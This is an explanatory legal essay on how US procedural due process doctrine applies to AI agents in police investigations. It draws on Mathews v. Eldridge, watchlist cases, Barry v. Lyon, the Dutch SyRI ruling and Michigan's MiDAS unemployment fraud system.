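# Procedural due process for AI agents in law enforcement investigations

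## What due process asks, and what AI agents do in an investigation

Procedural due process is the rule in United States constitutional law that the government must use fair procedures when it takes away a person's life, liberty or property. It comes from the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth, which binds the states. Both forbid taking "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Courts have read those words to require notice, a hearing, and a decision-maker with no stake in the result. Notice tells the person what the government is doing, on what basis, and how to answer. A hearing can be anything from an exchange of letters to something close to a trial. The government owes this process only when it takes away life, liberty or property, which lawyers call a deprivation.

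Procedural due process developed around human officials, such as the caseworker who thinks a family no longer qualifies for welfare or the officer who seizes a car. A lawyer can name these people, call them to a hearing and ask why they acted. Companies now offer police forces software that runs a series of searches by itself and gives a detective the result. This makes it harder to identify who decided that a particular person deserved a closer look, and whom that person can ask about the decision.

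### From *Goldberg* to *Mathews*

The modern law starts with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been stopping welfare payments to people its officials judged ineligible. Recipients got a letter with reasons seven days ahead and could reply in writing, but they could appear in person only at a state hearing after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the hearing had to come first, because a family that loses welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while it waits. The Court also required timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance for recipients to speak and confront hostile witnesses, the right to bring their own lawyer, and a reasoned decision based only on the law and the evidence from the hearing. The decision-maker could already know something about the case but could not have taken part in the decision under review.

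Part of the Court's reasoning is relevant to automation. Under the city's procedure, the caseworker presented the recipient's side of the story to the official who decided the case. The Court thought this unsafe because the caseworker had usually also gathered the facts against the recipient. Software that assembles a case and then summarizes it for a detective has the same two roles.

Read broadly, *Goldberg* would have put a small trial in front of a great many government decisions. The Court pulled back six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which supplied the test that courts still use. To decide what process a person should get, and when, a court weighs:

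1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest wrongly, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that more procedure would cost.

George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire. He answered that his condition had not improved and listed the doctors who had treated him. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability was over, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more information. He disputed one point about his condition and replied that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits ended that summer. He could still have had a full hearing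 later, with payment of the missed benefits if he won, but he sued, arguing that the hearing should have come before the benefits stopped.

On the first factor, the Court ranked Eldridge's interest below a welfare family's because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and he might qualify for other public aid, though it acknowledged that a hearing decision could take more than a year. On the second, the Court thought a hearing in person would add little. The decision depended mostly on reports from medical specialists, which the Court considered more reliable than the contested testimony typical of a welfare dispute, and Eldridge could read the agency's file and respond in writing. The two sides disagreed about the agency's error rate, with figures ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed to a hearing, and the Court gave neither figure much weight. On the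 third factor, it considered the cost of extra hearings and of paying people later found ineligible, which might reduce the money available for other recipients.

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that because of the cutoff, the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and all slept in one bed.

The Court attached no weights to the three factors, so the test alone seldom predicts a result. But it makes a procedure's reliability a constitutional question. Other things equal, a process that errs more often needs more safeguards, whether a clerk or a model makes the errors.

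Police work fits this scheme badly. Suspects are not warned before a search. Usually a judge first reads a sworn application from one side, and the suspect can respond only after officers have arrived. In many investigations, the suspect never gets that chance. *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026), a white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that police frequently investigate people they never arrest or charge, and in the process store sensitive information about them and their relatives, neighbors and coworkers.

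### What makes a system an agent

Much of the AI that police already use answers a single question and then stops. In a face search, an officer submits a photograph and the software returns a ranked list of similar faces from a database, such as a collection of booking photographs. A person then has to look at the list and decide whether any of the faces deserves attention.

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out several steps, such as searches and database queries, without a person dictating each one. It may query one database, read the result, and choose its next query based on that result. A decision chain is a series of such steps that runs from a first trigger to an official act against a person, with each step using the output of the one before. A checkpoint is a point in the chain where a person must decide before the next step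 can happen. A tool that produces a single output has checkpoints by default, because nothing follows until someone acts on the answer, but an agent has them only if someone builds them in.

This difference affects oversight. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five classes by what each lets officials and citizens do. Hand-coded systems apply rules that people wrote. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, and experts can inspect those rules. Black-box systems, which include face recognition, also learn from data, but even experts cannot usefully inspect the rules they learn. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, are black boxes that a supplier usually trains for broad use and an agency then adapts. Agentic systems are mostly general-purpose models with tools attached,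 and they act on their surroundings over time.

Each of the last three classes is a subset of the one before, so agents share the faults of the broader classes. An agent's model is hard to inspect, and its fluent explanations may not reflect the real basis of its output. An overseer of a classifier can check whether a given output was correct, but Rystrøm and colleagues argue that an agent's overseer has to review the process, checking whether the guardrails suit the task and whether someone can watch the system and intervene while it runs. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because it no longer attaches to distinct moments of decision.

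This argument is based on how the systems work, not on an experiment, and its example of an agent is Bürokratt, an Estonian assistant for public services. The reasoning still applies to police investigations. A supervisor who checks a face match in the middle of a chain and finds it reasonable still does not know why the agent searched for that face in that database, which other people it had already dropped, or whether the detective ever saw the results of a search that pointed elsewhere. Answering those questions requires the trace, the stored record of the agent's queries, tool calls, inputs and outputs. Rystrøm and colleagues also report that no current evaluation accurately captures how well agents perform administrative tasks, which a court would want to know when applying the second *Mathews* factor to an agent.

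### Night Shift

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company best known for cameras that read license plates, announced a set of AI tools called Flock Intelligence on August 7, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech*, 2025). The tool closest to an agent was Night Shift. *Amplified Intelligence* (Langley, 2025), a post by the company's chief executive, gives the example of an investigator who has noticed that suspects carry stolen goods across the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland each night. The investigator describes the pattern, and Night Shift looks for vehicles that fit it, runs additional searches, and returns a list of leads before the next shift begins. (A lead is information that justifies further investigation but not, by itself, a search or an arrest.) Officers can also queue a bulletin with a partial plate number and leave the tool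 to search several databases, match records across jurisdictions, and suggest next steps.

Langley calls this arrangement "middle-to-middle". A detective receives a case, and the software does the middle part of the work, which Langley regards as mostly rote. A person then judges the results, makes the decisions and deals with the people involved.

Police1's *Up close*, a Flock-sponsored article from a police chiefs' conference later that year, describes a fuller sequence. Langley described an investigation into armored truck robberies in which he could search every camera in the city, identify the cars tailing the trucks, check police records for prior arrests and notify someone, all in under a minute. In his demonstration, the tool also automatically built hotlists, which are lists of plates that set off an alert when a camera reads one of them. An officer can therefore stop a car before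 anyone has reviewed why its plate was listed. Langley responded to such concerns by saying that a person can recreate everything the tool does, and that nobody can tell a court "The AI said he's a suspect."

A year later the product had a new name, OS Investigate, and was still in testing. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* relayed an August 2026 investigation by WIRED, whose reporters had reconstructed the tool from files exposed by Flock's login pages. Fourteen of the ready-made prompts they examined needed no license plate, name or physical description. An officer supplies a place, a period and a behavior, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit. One prompt directs the tool to find people with more than two arrests in two years, map their homes and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them. The files did not show the model's underlying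 instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so the reconstruction is better evidence of the features the tool offers officers than of how it behaves in use. Flock did not dispute the features, but told WIRED that it was developing the tool with a small group of police partners and might change it before any wider release.

Its prospects are unclear. Flock announced on December 2, 2026 that it was cutting nearly 400 jobs, about 28% of its staff (ABC News, *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards*, 2026). Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* describes a new focus on drones, plate readers and community safety, and the product menu on the company's site at the time listed neither Night Shift nor OS Investigate. Flock may still be testing the tool, or it may have shelved it.

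### Genesis

Cellebrite, whose tools many police forces use to extract data from phones, is further along. Its product Genesis entered early access in March 2026. More than 800 users and 300 agencies worked live cases with it in that period, according to the company's release, carried by Forensic Focus as *Cellebrite Launches The New Age Of Investigations With Genesis, Now Generally Available*. Genesis became generally available to public agencies in June, and by late August Cellebrite was also selling it in Britain and Australia, according to Police Magazine's *Cellebrite Genesis for Enterprise Now Generally Available* (2026).

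An investigator uploads the evidence in a case, which may include phone extractions, call records, jail calls and video, and asks questions in plain language. Genesis works through the material, builds timelines and maps, proposes follow-up questions and links each answer to its source. Cellebrite's post on its AI products describes "agentic" AI as prompting next steps, surfacing leads and working through evidence "autonomously within defined guardrails". Its product page also advertises agents that are built from a police team's own standard procedures and "work around the clock". One component, Deep Investigator, reads the raw databases behind phone apps. Investigators can run it on every question or let Genesis decide when it would help, in which case the software chooses a modest step for itself.

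Genesis has tighter limits than Night Shift. It analyzes only what someone has uploaded, within a single case, and does not search the internet, so it cannot find someone new through a plate-reader network. Investigators can restrict it to the terms of their search warrant, though the release presents this restriction as optional. The system logs every query and action with the user's identity and the time. Cellebrite says the investigating team verifies the results, judges their relevance and decides what moves forward.

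The company's success stories still suggest how much weight the output carries. In one, published in Police Magazine, Genesis found information that a manual review of a suspect's device had missed, which gave investigators probable cause for an arrest after a year of work. Probable cause is the level of evidence that the Fourth Amendment requires for an arrest and for most search warrants. In another, investigators queried the phone data of a student who had threatened a school shooting and, within five prompts, identified a second student across the country, whom they then apprehended. People acted on the finding in both cases, but neither story describes how they checked it first, and cases a vendor picked as its best cannot show how often the leads are wrong. One early user, the head of a New Jersey prosecutor's forensic lab, did say that his team still validates everything.

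### How far it has gone

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University who studies policing technology, warns of "agentic policing", in which AI agents carry out investigative work. He discussed agentic AI in September 2026 on the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *Flock is Just the Beginning* (2026). The producers added a clarification that his account was theoretical and described a tool police may use in the future, not one in active use today. According to the same page, law enforcement now uses 238 AI systems, so the clarification applies to agents and not to AI in general.

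The clarification seems to conflict with the fact that 300 agencies were trying one company's "agentic" product by June. Much of the conflict comes from the word "agentic", which vendors apply to software that chooses its own next step while reading a fixed body of evidence. Police do use that kind of software. The nearest example of an agent that searches one outside database after another and returns a named suspect is OS Investigate, which was in limited testing in August 2026. Neither company describes a product that drafts a warrant application or recommends an arrest. The clarification therefore seems right about the whole process, from evidence to arrest recommendation, but too broad about the individual steps. It is still conceivable that a government agency would automate the whole process, since Michigan's unemployment office once let software carry cases from a data mismatch to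 a finding of fraud.

Even with better definitions, people would still disagree about the middle of an investigation. The software chooses which vehicles to pursue and whose records to pull, and a detective then chooses among the leads it returns, so the vendors' claim that humans decide is true only of the end of the process. The wording of an officer's request also affects what the software returns. Chad Marlow, an attorney at the ACLU, told WIRED that asking whether there are criminal patterns will produce different results from ordering the software to find some. Flock's newer safeguards, including a case code that officers must attach to each search by the end of 2026, are designed for searches that a person starts. Critics quoted by The Next Web doubt that the safeguards would catch leads a machine generates.

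A detective who searches by hand also rules out cars and names, and may not record why. A complete log of an agent's steps could be easier to examine than the detective's search, provided someone keeps the log and lets the right people read it.

Meanwhile, the practical obstacles to linking databases are shrinking. An agent can only link databases it can access, and the ACLU describes Axon, Flock and Motorola as approaching their goal of becoming operating systems for police departments. A platform that already holds license plate reads, dispatch logs and case files gives an agent most of the data it would need.

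### A burglary in six steps

An invented case shows what the full chain would look like. Someone breaks into a house one evening. A neighbor's camera catches a gray sedan pulling away, with four characters of its plate legible, and a slightly blurred face. A detective gives the recording to an agent, asks it to identify the burglar, and goes home. Overnight the agent does the following:

1. It takes in the partial plate and a camera still of the face.
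2. It searches plate-reader records for gray sedans near the house that evening whose plates fit, and settles on one of several.
3. It runs a face search with the still against booking photographs and keeps one man from the ranked results.
4. It links the man to an address, using commercial records that also place the sedan's registered owner there.
5. It drafts an application for a warrant to search the address.
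6. It recommends that police arrest him.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are close to what Flock and WIRED have described. Step 3 adds a tool that police already use separately. The last two steps are extrapolation.

As the chain stands, the detective makes no decisions between handing over the recording and receiving a name, a photograph, an address and a finished draft by morning. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so if the agent chose the wrong sedan at step 2, the address at step 4 links the man to a car that was never at the house. The draft will read just as fluently despite the error.

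Before the agency acted, Eldridge got a letter that gave its tentative finding and reasons and invited him to reply. If police follow the recommendation in this case, the man gets no explanation or chance to reply beforehand. His first notice is officers arriving at his door, and they may not mention the agent.

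## Deprivation: which steps in a chain trigger a right to process

"Liberty" and "property" have technical meanings in the Due Process Clause, and *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) is the usual starting point. David Roth had a one-year contract to teach at a state university in Wisconsin, and the university let it lapse without giving him a reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because nothing in his contract or in state law entitled him to a second year. Under *Roth*, property includes any benefit that a person can legitimately claim under a statute, contract or other settled rule, but wanting or needing the benefit is not enough. Food assistance qualifies because federal law promises it to every household that meets the criteria. Liberty includes freedom from physical restraint and the freedom to marry, raise children and work in an ordinary occupation.

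Neither "liberty" nor "property" covers an interest in not being a suspect. The man in the burglary example might object strongly to the agent's searches, but he still had his liberty and property until police acted on the results.

### Why most investigative steps do not count

The leading case on investigations arose in Louisiana. In 1959 the federal Commission on Civil Rights had some 67 complaints from Black citizens there who alleged that they had lost their right to vote because of their race. Local voting registrars refused to answer the Commission's 315 written questions, so it summoned them to a hearing in Shreveport. It would not tell them who had complained or exactly what the complaints alleged, or let them cross-examine witnesses. The registrars sued, along with several private citizens it had also summoned.

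The registrars lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hannah v. Larche* (1960). The Court distinguished between agencies that make binding decisions about legal rights, which must use procedures like those of a court, and agencies that only gather facts. The Commission held no trials, issued no orders and punished nobody. The registrars argued that the hearing could still expose them to public scorn, cost them their jobs and lead to prosecution. The Court called these harms conjectural and said that even if they occurred, they would not result from anything the Commission had decided. It also reasoned that letting everyone affected cross-examine every witness could make an investigation endless, and noted that grand juries had never let the people they investigated question their accusers.

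The Court in *Hannah* was willing to withhold these rights partly because anyone under investigation would receive all the usual safeguards if a formal proceeding followed. This reasoning assumes that the later proceeding will examine the facts afresh, which matters a good deal for automated investigations.

*SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984) extended the rule to people who do not know about an investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspected Harry Magnuson and others of illegal trading in mining shares, and it subpoenaed records from several parties. Magnuson and a brokerage firm, O'Brien, wanted notice whenever the SEC subpoenaed someone else, so that they could object before the SEC obtained the records. A federal appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the Due Process Clause did not apply because an administrative investigation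 "adjudicates no legal rights".

The Court also had practical reasons. The SEC often starts with a suspicious pattern of trades and doesn't know which of thousands of buyers broke the law, so a notice requirement would force it to work out when someone had become a "target". And a target who knew about every subpoena could follow the investigation, destroy documents, intimidate witnesses or move money out of reach. The Court acknowledged that its ruling would keep some people from ever objecting to an improper subpoena.

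Most of the burglary agent's work fits within *O'Brien*. The plate reads, booking photographs and address records all belonged to someone other than the suspect. Magnuson and O'Brien could not rely on the Fourth Amendment either, because under the law at the time, people who gave information to a third party could not object when that party handed it to the government. The Court has since narrowed that rule, holding in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for a person's cell phone location history. But *Carpenter* only restricts what police may collect and does not give the person a hearing about what police infer from it.

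### Arrest and detention

The agent's final recommendation is an arrest, which takes away a person's liberty. The Supreme Court mostly relies on the Fourth Amendment, rather than the Due Process Clause, to set the procedure for arrests.

It made that choice in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), a case about two people who were arrested without a warrant and detained for a substantial period on a prosecutor's decision alone. The Court held that a judge or grand jury must find probable cause before the state can significantly restrict a suspect's liberty while he awaits trial. A concurring justice preferred to rely on the Due Process Clause. The majority answered, in a passage the Court later quoted in *Manuel v. Joliet* (2017), that the Fourth Amendment "was tailored explicitly for the criminal justice system". The choice left suspects with less protection than *Goldberg* gave welfare recipients,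 who could speak and confront witnesses before they lost their benefits, because under *Gerstein* a judge can find probable cause without hearing from the suspect.

*Albright v. Oliver*, a 1994 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a chain of inferences by a human detective. An informant told Roger Oliver, a detective in Macomb, Illinois, that she had bought cocaine from John Albright, Jr. The powder was baking powder, so a grand jury indicted John Albright for selling a look-alike drug. When Oliver went to arrest him, he found a retired pharmacist in his sixties. Oliver ruled out one of the pharmacist's sons, then asked the informant whether the seller was the other son, Kevin, and she said yes. Kevin Albright surrendered and posted bond, and a court later dismissed the case because the charge did not describe a crime under Illinois law.

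Albright sued, claiming a substantive due process right to be free from prosecution without probable cause. Substantive due process limits what the government may do, however fair its procedures are. Four justices held that the Fourth Amendment was the right basis for a claim like his, and three others rejected his claim for different reasons. The Court did not rule on procedural due process because Albright had not raised it. Justice Scalia, in a concurrence, thought it unlikely that due process requires anything more for an arrest than the Fourth Amendment does.

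*Manuel* dealt with detention after a judge has approved it. Elijah Manuel alleged that police in Joliet, Illinois, found a vitamin bottle of pills on him during a traffic stop in 2011. A field test showed no illegal drugs. A technician at the station got the same result but reported that one pill was probably ecstasy. A judge approved Manuel's detention based solely on a criminal complaint that relied on false statements, and he spent 48 days in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge's approval did not end his Fourth Amendment claim or turn it into a due process claim, because the judge had received only fabrications. Since Manuel alleged deliberate falsehoods, the case does not settle what happens when an officer believes a machine's error and passes it on to a judge.

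At a criminal trial, the Due Process Clause still requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the defendant, and forbids them to use testimony they know is false. It also applies when an investigation has civil consequences. For example, if police seize a car and the state wants to keep it, the owner has a right to a timely forfeiture hearing, as the Court confirmed in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024). But the man in the burglary example has no due process right to a hearing before his arrest. If police seek a warrant, his main protection at that stage is the judge who reads the application.

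### Flags and lists

Between a database search and an arrest, the government may label someone by putting him on a list, marking his file or sharing his name with other agencies. Whether this is a deprivation depends mainly on what happens to people with the label.

In 1972, the police chiefs of Louisville, Kentucky, and the surrounding county sent about 800 merchants a flyer with the names and photographs of "active shoplifters". The flyer included Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had been arrested for shoplifting the year before but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge shortly after the flyer went out. Davis's supervisor warned him not to get into a similar situation again. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that harm to a person's reputation, by itself, is not a loss of liberty or property. Davis could sue for defamation under state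 law, but he had no due process right to a hearing before the police distributed the flyer.

The Court had to explain an earlier case that seemed to favor Davis. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted a notice in liquor stores naming a woman as an excessive drinker, and state law then barred the stores from selling to her for a year. The Court had held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing. In *Paul*, it said that she, unlike Davis, had lost a legal right, the right to buy alcohol. Under the resulting rule, which lower courts call "stigma-plus", a plaintiff has to show that the government made a damaging statement about her and also changed her legal status or took something tangible from her.

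Two cases on terrorism lists show how much the second requirement matters. The No Fly List bars people from boarding flights to, from or within the United States. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon considered the claims of thirteen travelers who could not fly. When they filed complaints, the government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. The court found that they had lost a protected liberty to travel internationally. Their stigma-plus claim also succeeded, because the list marked them as suspected terrorists and also legally barred them from flying. The court applied the *Mathews* test, found the complaint procedure inadequate, and ordered the government to write a new one that would give people on the list notice and a chance to respond. In its *Opinion and Order* (2016), the same court concluded that the revised procedure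 met most of these requirements "in principle", and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2019.

The No Fly List is a small part of a larger watchlist, the Terrorist Screening Database, which had more than a million names by 2021, according to Halliday and Hanna (2021), in *Case Summary*. People on the larger list can usually still fly but may face long delays, searches and questioning. Twenty-three people who believed they were on it sued, claiming interests in travel and in freedom from what the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2019) called "false governmental stigmatization as a terrorist". That court ruled for them, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), holding that they had not lost any liberty that the Due Process Clause protects. The Fourth Circuit considered delays at airports and borders too ordinary to count as such a loss, and it found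 the stigma claim weaker because the government did not publish the list.

Because there was no deprivation, the court did not have to decide whether the existing procedures were adequate. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2021) reported that the court said a right to more procedure would be doubtful in any case, because the government's interest in security was strong and the private interests were comparatively weak. Halliday and Hanna note that the Sixth and Tenth Circuits had also upheld such watchlists.

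The distinction between a ban and a delay is workable, but its application depends heavily on how bad each delay is. *4th Circuit panel rejects rights to travel and to due process*, from the advocacy site Papers, Please!, objected that the court had brushed aside detentions, many of them at gunpoint. *Elhady Reversed*, an essay published by the George Washington Law Review, argues that courts, by habitually deferring to claims of national security, give too little weight to the harm people suffer. Someone detained at gunpoint could bring a separate Fourth Amendment claim about that stop, but even if he won, he would stay on the list and could be detained the same way on his next trip.

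The hotlists that AI agents may build for police raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A driver whose plate is on a hotlist can still drive, but an officer may stop her whenever a camera reads the plate. Her situation is closer to *Elhady* than to *Latif*. The profile an agent compiles for a detective is even further from a deprivation, since nobody publishes it and it has no legal effect by itself.

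### *Barry v. Lyon*: when a match stops the food

A flag can also lead directly to the loss or reduction of a benefit. From October 2011, Michigan law denied public assistance to anyone subject to arrest on an outstanding felony warrant. The state built a program, the "fugitive felon interface", that compared its list of aid recipients with the warrants in the state police database. After a match, according to *Barry v. Corrigan* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, January 2015), the benefits computer set the person's file to close, produced a notice and scheduled the date on which payments would stop or fall. The comparison produced 4,562 matches in January and February 2013.

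The notice informed recipients that they or someone in their group were "not eligible for assistance due to a criminal justice disqualification" and that they should contact local law enforcement to resolve it. It did not identify the person, the crime or the agency that issued the warrant. Recipients who called the benefits department for details would not have learned more, because staff had instructions not to disclose anyone's status as a fugitive felon.

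Walter Barry, a mentally disabled man who lived with his mother in Detroit, received $186 a month in food assistance. The Sixth Circuit's *Barry v. Lyon* (2016) recounts what happened after he got one of these notices in December 2012:

- His mother took him to the police, who fingerprinted him and confirmed in writing that he had no criminal history with the department. In January 2013 an administrative judge ordered the state to restore his benefits, a day before they were due to stop.
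- In May an employee of the department's inspector general found a 1989 felony warrant in Barry's name. His caseworker wrote that "the worker had to follow procedure and close the case again". His July benefits did not arrive until after he had sued.
- Police then worked out that his brother Darryl had given Walter's name when officers arrested him about 25 years earlier. In October a county email stated that the case had ended in 1989 and that the record would come out of the database.
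- In September 2014 the inspector general's office called his mother to say he had outstanding warrants. She took him back to the police, who found his name still in the system.

Donitha Copeland, another plaintiff, was a victim of identity theft. The warrant in her name was for bad checks written in Kalamazoo, a city she had never visited. To clear it, she had to travel there and turn herself in, and she spent eight hours in jail. The prosecution ended when photographs showed that someone else had written the checks.

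Michigan argued that the real cause of these injuries was bad data in the police database, which the benefits department did not control. The trial court rejected this, reasoning that the records had not harmed the plaintiffs until the department used them to cut off assistance, and the Sixth Circuit agreed. A wrong database entry was not itself a deprivation, but it led to one when Michigan used it to decide who received benefits.

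The plaintiffs won on two grounds. Under federal law, a state can deny food assistance to a fugitive only if the person is fleeing to avoid prosecution and the authorities are actively seeking him. A warrant alone does not prove either condition, so Michigan's automatic rule was invalid. The notice also violated the Due Process Clause because recipients could not tell from it whether to contest the decision or what they would need to prove, and telling them to call someone else did not cure this.

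The trial court's order followed these two grounds. It barred the state from automatically disqualifying people from food assistance because of a warrant, without first determining that they were fleeing and that police were actively looking for them. It also required each notice to name the person, identify the warrant and the jurisdiction that issued it, give a contact who knew the basis for the decision, and explain how to regain full benefits. *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process*, a page by the ACLU of Michigan, which helped represent the plaintiffs, puts the class at about 20,000 people and the back benefits at an estimated $60 million.

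The part of the *Barry* order that barred automatic decisions rested on the food assistance statute. The constitutional holding was about notice. If Congress had made any outstanding warrant disqualifying, Michigan might have been able to keep its automatic match and fix only the notice letter.

The state also pointed out that hearings had reversed only 13 disqualifications between February 2013 and August 2014. This is weak evidence that the matches were accurate, because people who did not know which warrant they were supposed to have, or whose it was, would have struggled to win a hearing, and many probably did not ask for one. The trial court considered the number irrelevant because the plaintiffs were challenging the notice and the automatic rule, both of which could be unlawful even when the warrant was real.

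### Does anyone get process before the end?

These cases suggest an argument that a police department could make about an AI agent:

1. The government owes process only when it deprives someone of liberty or property.
2. No single step that an investigating agent takes is a deprivation.
3. Therefore the government owes no process until the chain ends in an official act, such as an arrest or the loss of a benefit.

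Premise 1 is settled law. Premise 2 is true of most searches, matches and rankings, but whether it holds depends on what the department has connected to the agent's output. A match that closes a benefits file is part of a deprivation, as in *Barry*, and so is adding a name to a list that bars people from flying. If a caseworker in Michigan had instead received the match as a lead to check, no process would have been due at that point. To show that premise 2 holds, a department therefore has to describe the agent's model and identify which systems act on the results without further review.

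Even if premise 2 holds, one can object that process at the end may come too late, because the earlier steps have already fixed the outcome. If the burglary agent picked the wrong sedan, a hearing limited to whether the man lives at the sedan owner's address would only confirm a fact unrelated to the burglary. In a real case, Barry won a hearing, but the judge had no control over the police database, and within months he lost his benefits again because of the same warrant.

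*Hannah* offers an answer to the objection only where the later proceeding starts over. At a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove who committed the burglary, and the defense can challenge the agent's choice of sedan if it learns how the agent made that choice. Most administrative hearings are much shorter, and many criminal cases end in a plea before anyone examines the investigation. In those cases, the objection is a strong reason to make the final process cover the earlier steps. The order in *Barry* did this to a limited extent by requiring notices to identify the warrant behind the match. The objection does not show that the government must give notice at each step as it happens.

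There is also a good reason not to require that. A burglar who learned that police had searched for his plate could get rid of the stolen goods before morning. This was one practical concern in *O'Brien*, and it applies equally to a search by an agent. The other was that it is hard to know when someone has become a target. That may be less of a problem here, because an agent with a complete trace would record when it narrowed its search from several gray sedans to one. Still, secrecy is necessary only while disclosure could harm the investigation, which is a reason to delay notice rather than withhold it forever.

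An agent may examine a dozen drivers, keep a file on each and recommend that police arrest one. If process is due only at the final step, the other eleven never get any, even if their files contain serious errors. US constitutional law mostly accepts this result, but Congress can require more process and has done so for bank records. Under the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *O'Brien*, customers have certain rights to learn that an agency has subpoenaed their records and to challenge the subpoena in court. They must object quickly, the court must rule within seven days of the government's response, and the SEC can ask a judge for permission to delay the notice. The Act covers only some customers and some records, but it shows that investigators can work with a notice requirement if it has exceptions.

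### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court ruling covered people who had not been notified, but on different grounds. The case concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), a legal scheme that let Dutch authorities combine data from many agencies to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labor law. The data could come from 17 broad categories, including employment, debts, housing and education. A risk model used the combined data to pick out people who might deserve investigation. Analysts reviewed these results, and the ministry could then send a risk report to the agencies involved. The government kept the model secret, partly because it feared that people would change their behavior to avoid detection. It had no duty to inform the people in the reports, although they could ask whether they were in the register.

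In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court found that a risk report significantly affected the private life of the person it described, even though the report did not impose a fine or end a benefit. The court treated that effect as part of the interference the state had to justify. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the scheme was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. For example, people could not check how the model worked or defend themselves against a report they did not know about.

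In a US court, a due process claim fails at the first step unless the government has taken liberty or property. Under Article 8, a court first asks whether the government has interfered with private life, which happens much earlier in an investigation, and then whether the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. More people therefore have a claim under Article 8, but not all of them win or get a hearing. In the SyRI case, the court declared the legislation unenforceable but did not order notice for particular individuals.

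The judgment is easier to apply to police agents that search without starting from a particular offense. Dutch agencies used SyRI this way to screen whole neighborhoods, mostly poor ones. The burglary agent started from a reported crime, a video and a partial plate, so a court would probably find its overnight search easier to justify. The Flock prompt that searches for people with several recent arrests doesn't start from a particular offense, which makes it much more like SyRI.

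## An automated chain in full: Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

While Michigan's benefits department was matching food assistance recipients against arrest warrants, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated a much longer chain of decisions. On October 1, 2013, it switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could detect a discrepancy in someone's records, find that the person had committed fraud, impose a penalty and start collecting the money. The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By then MiDAS had played some part in fraud cases against 67,740 people, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (December 2020).

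The opinion comes from *Cahoo*, a lawsuit by former claimants that produced more than a dozen written rulings and an unusually detailed account of the chain. The judge described the MiDAS software as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", sets of if-then rules that the agency had supplied.

### From flag to seizure

A fully automated case went through these steps:

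1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the benefits a person had collected, looking back as far as six years. If the two seemed to conflict, it flagged the person.
2. It issued a multiple-choice questionnaire, by mail or through the person's online account. People who had chosen to go paperless got an email telling them to check the account, which did not mention fraud. Many had stopped claiming benefits long before and had little reason to log in.
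3. If no answer arrived within 10 days (14 for people who used paper mail), MiDAS found that the person had committed fraud. Certain answers had the same result.
4. It sent notices of the finding, ended benefits on any active claim, and demanded repayment plus a penalty. The person had 30 days to appeal.
5. If nobody appealed or paid, MiDAS had the state and federal tax authorities hand over the person's tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

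People were involved in many cases, though often only at the start. The plaintiffs first alleged that the agency hardly ever used human review, but they dropped that allegation and argued instead that the review was cursory. Employees could open a case after a former employer objected to a claim, and they could also make the fraud finding themselves, using the same logic trees.

The case log recorded a name next to each stage, or the word "batch" if the software had moved the case forward. The log for Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, showed that an employee opened the case and the software then moved it from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who reviewed the file still testified that an examiner had made the decision. The log was better evidence than this testimony, which the court might otherwise have had to accept.

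### The decision rules

Fraud under Michigan law required an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS could not determine intent, so it relied on the questionnaire. The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and MiDAS ignored the answer "No".

The second question asked why the person had felt entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers. Judge Alice Batchelder of the Sixth Circuit described the consequences in a 2023 dissent, which FindLaw published with the majority opinion. Choosing "I needed the money", or answering that someone else had filed or reported for them, led to a finding of fraud. Four other answers led to a finding that the state had overpaid by mistake. Only "Other" took a case out of automatic processing. None of the specific answers suited a person who had simply qualified for the benefits.

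The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programs, found that most of the fraud findings it reviewed resulted from people not returning the questionnaire.

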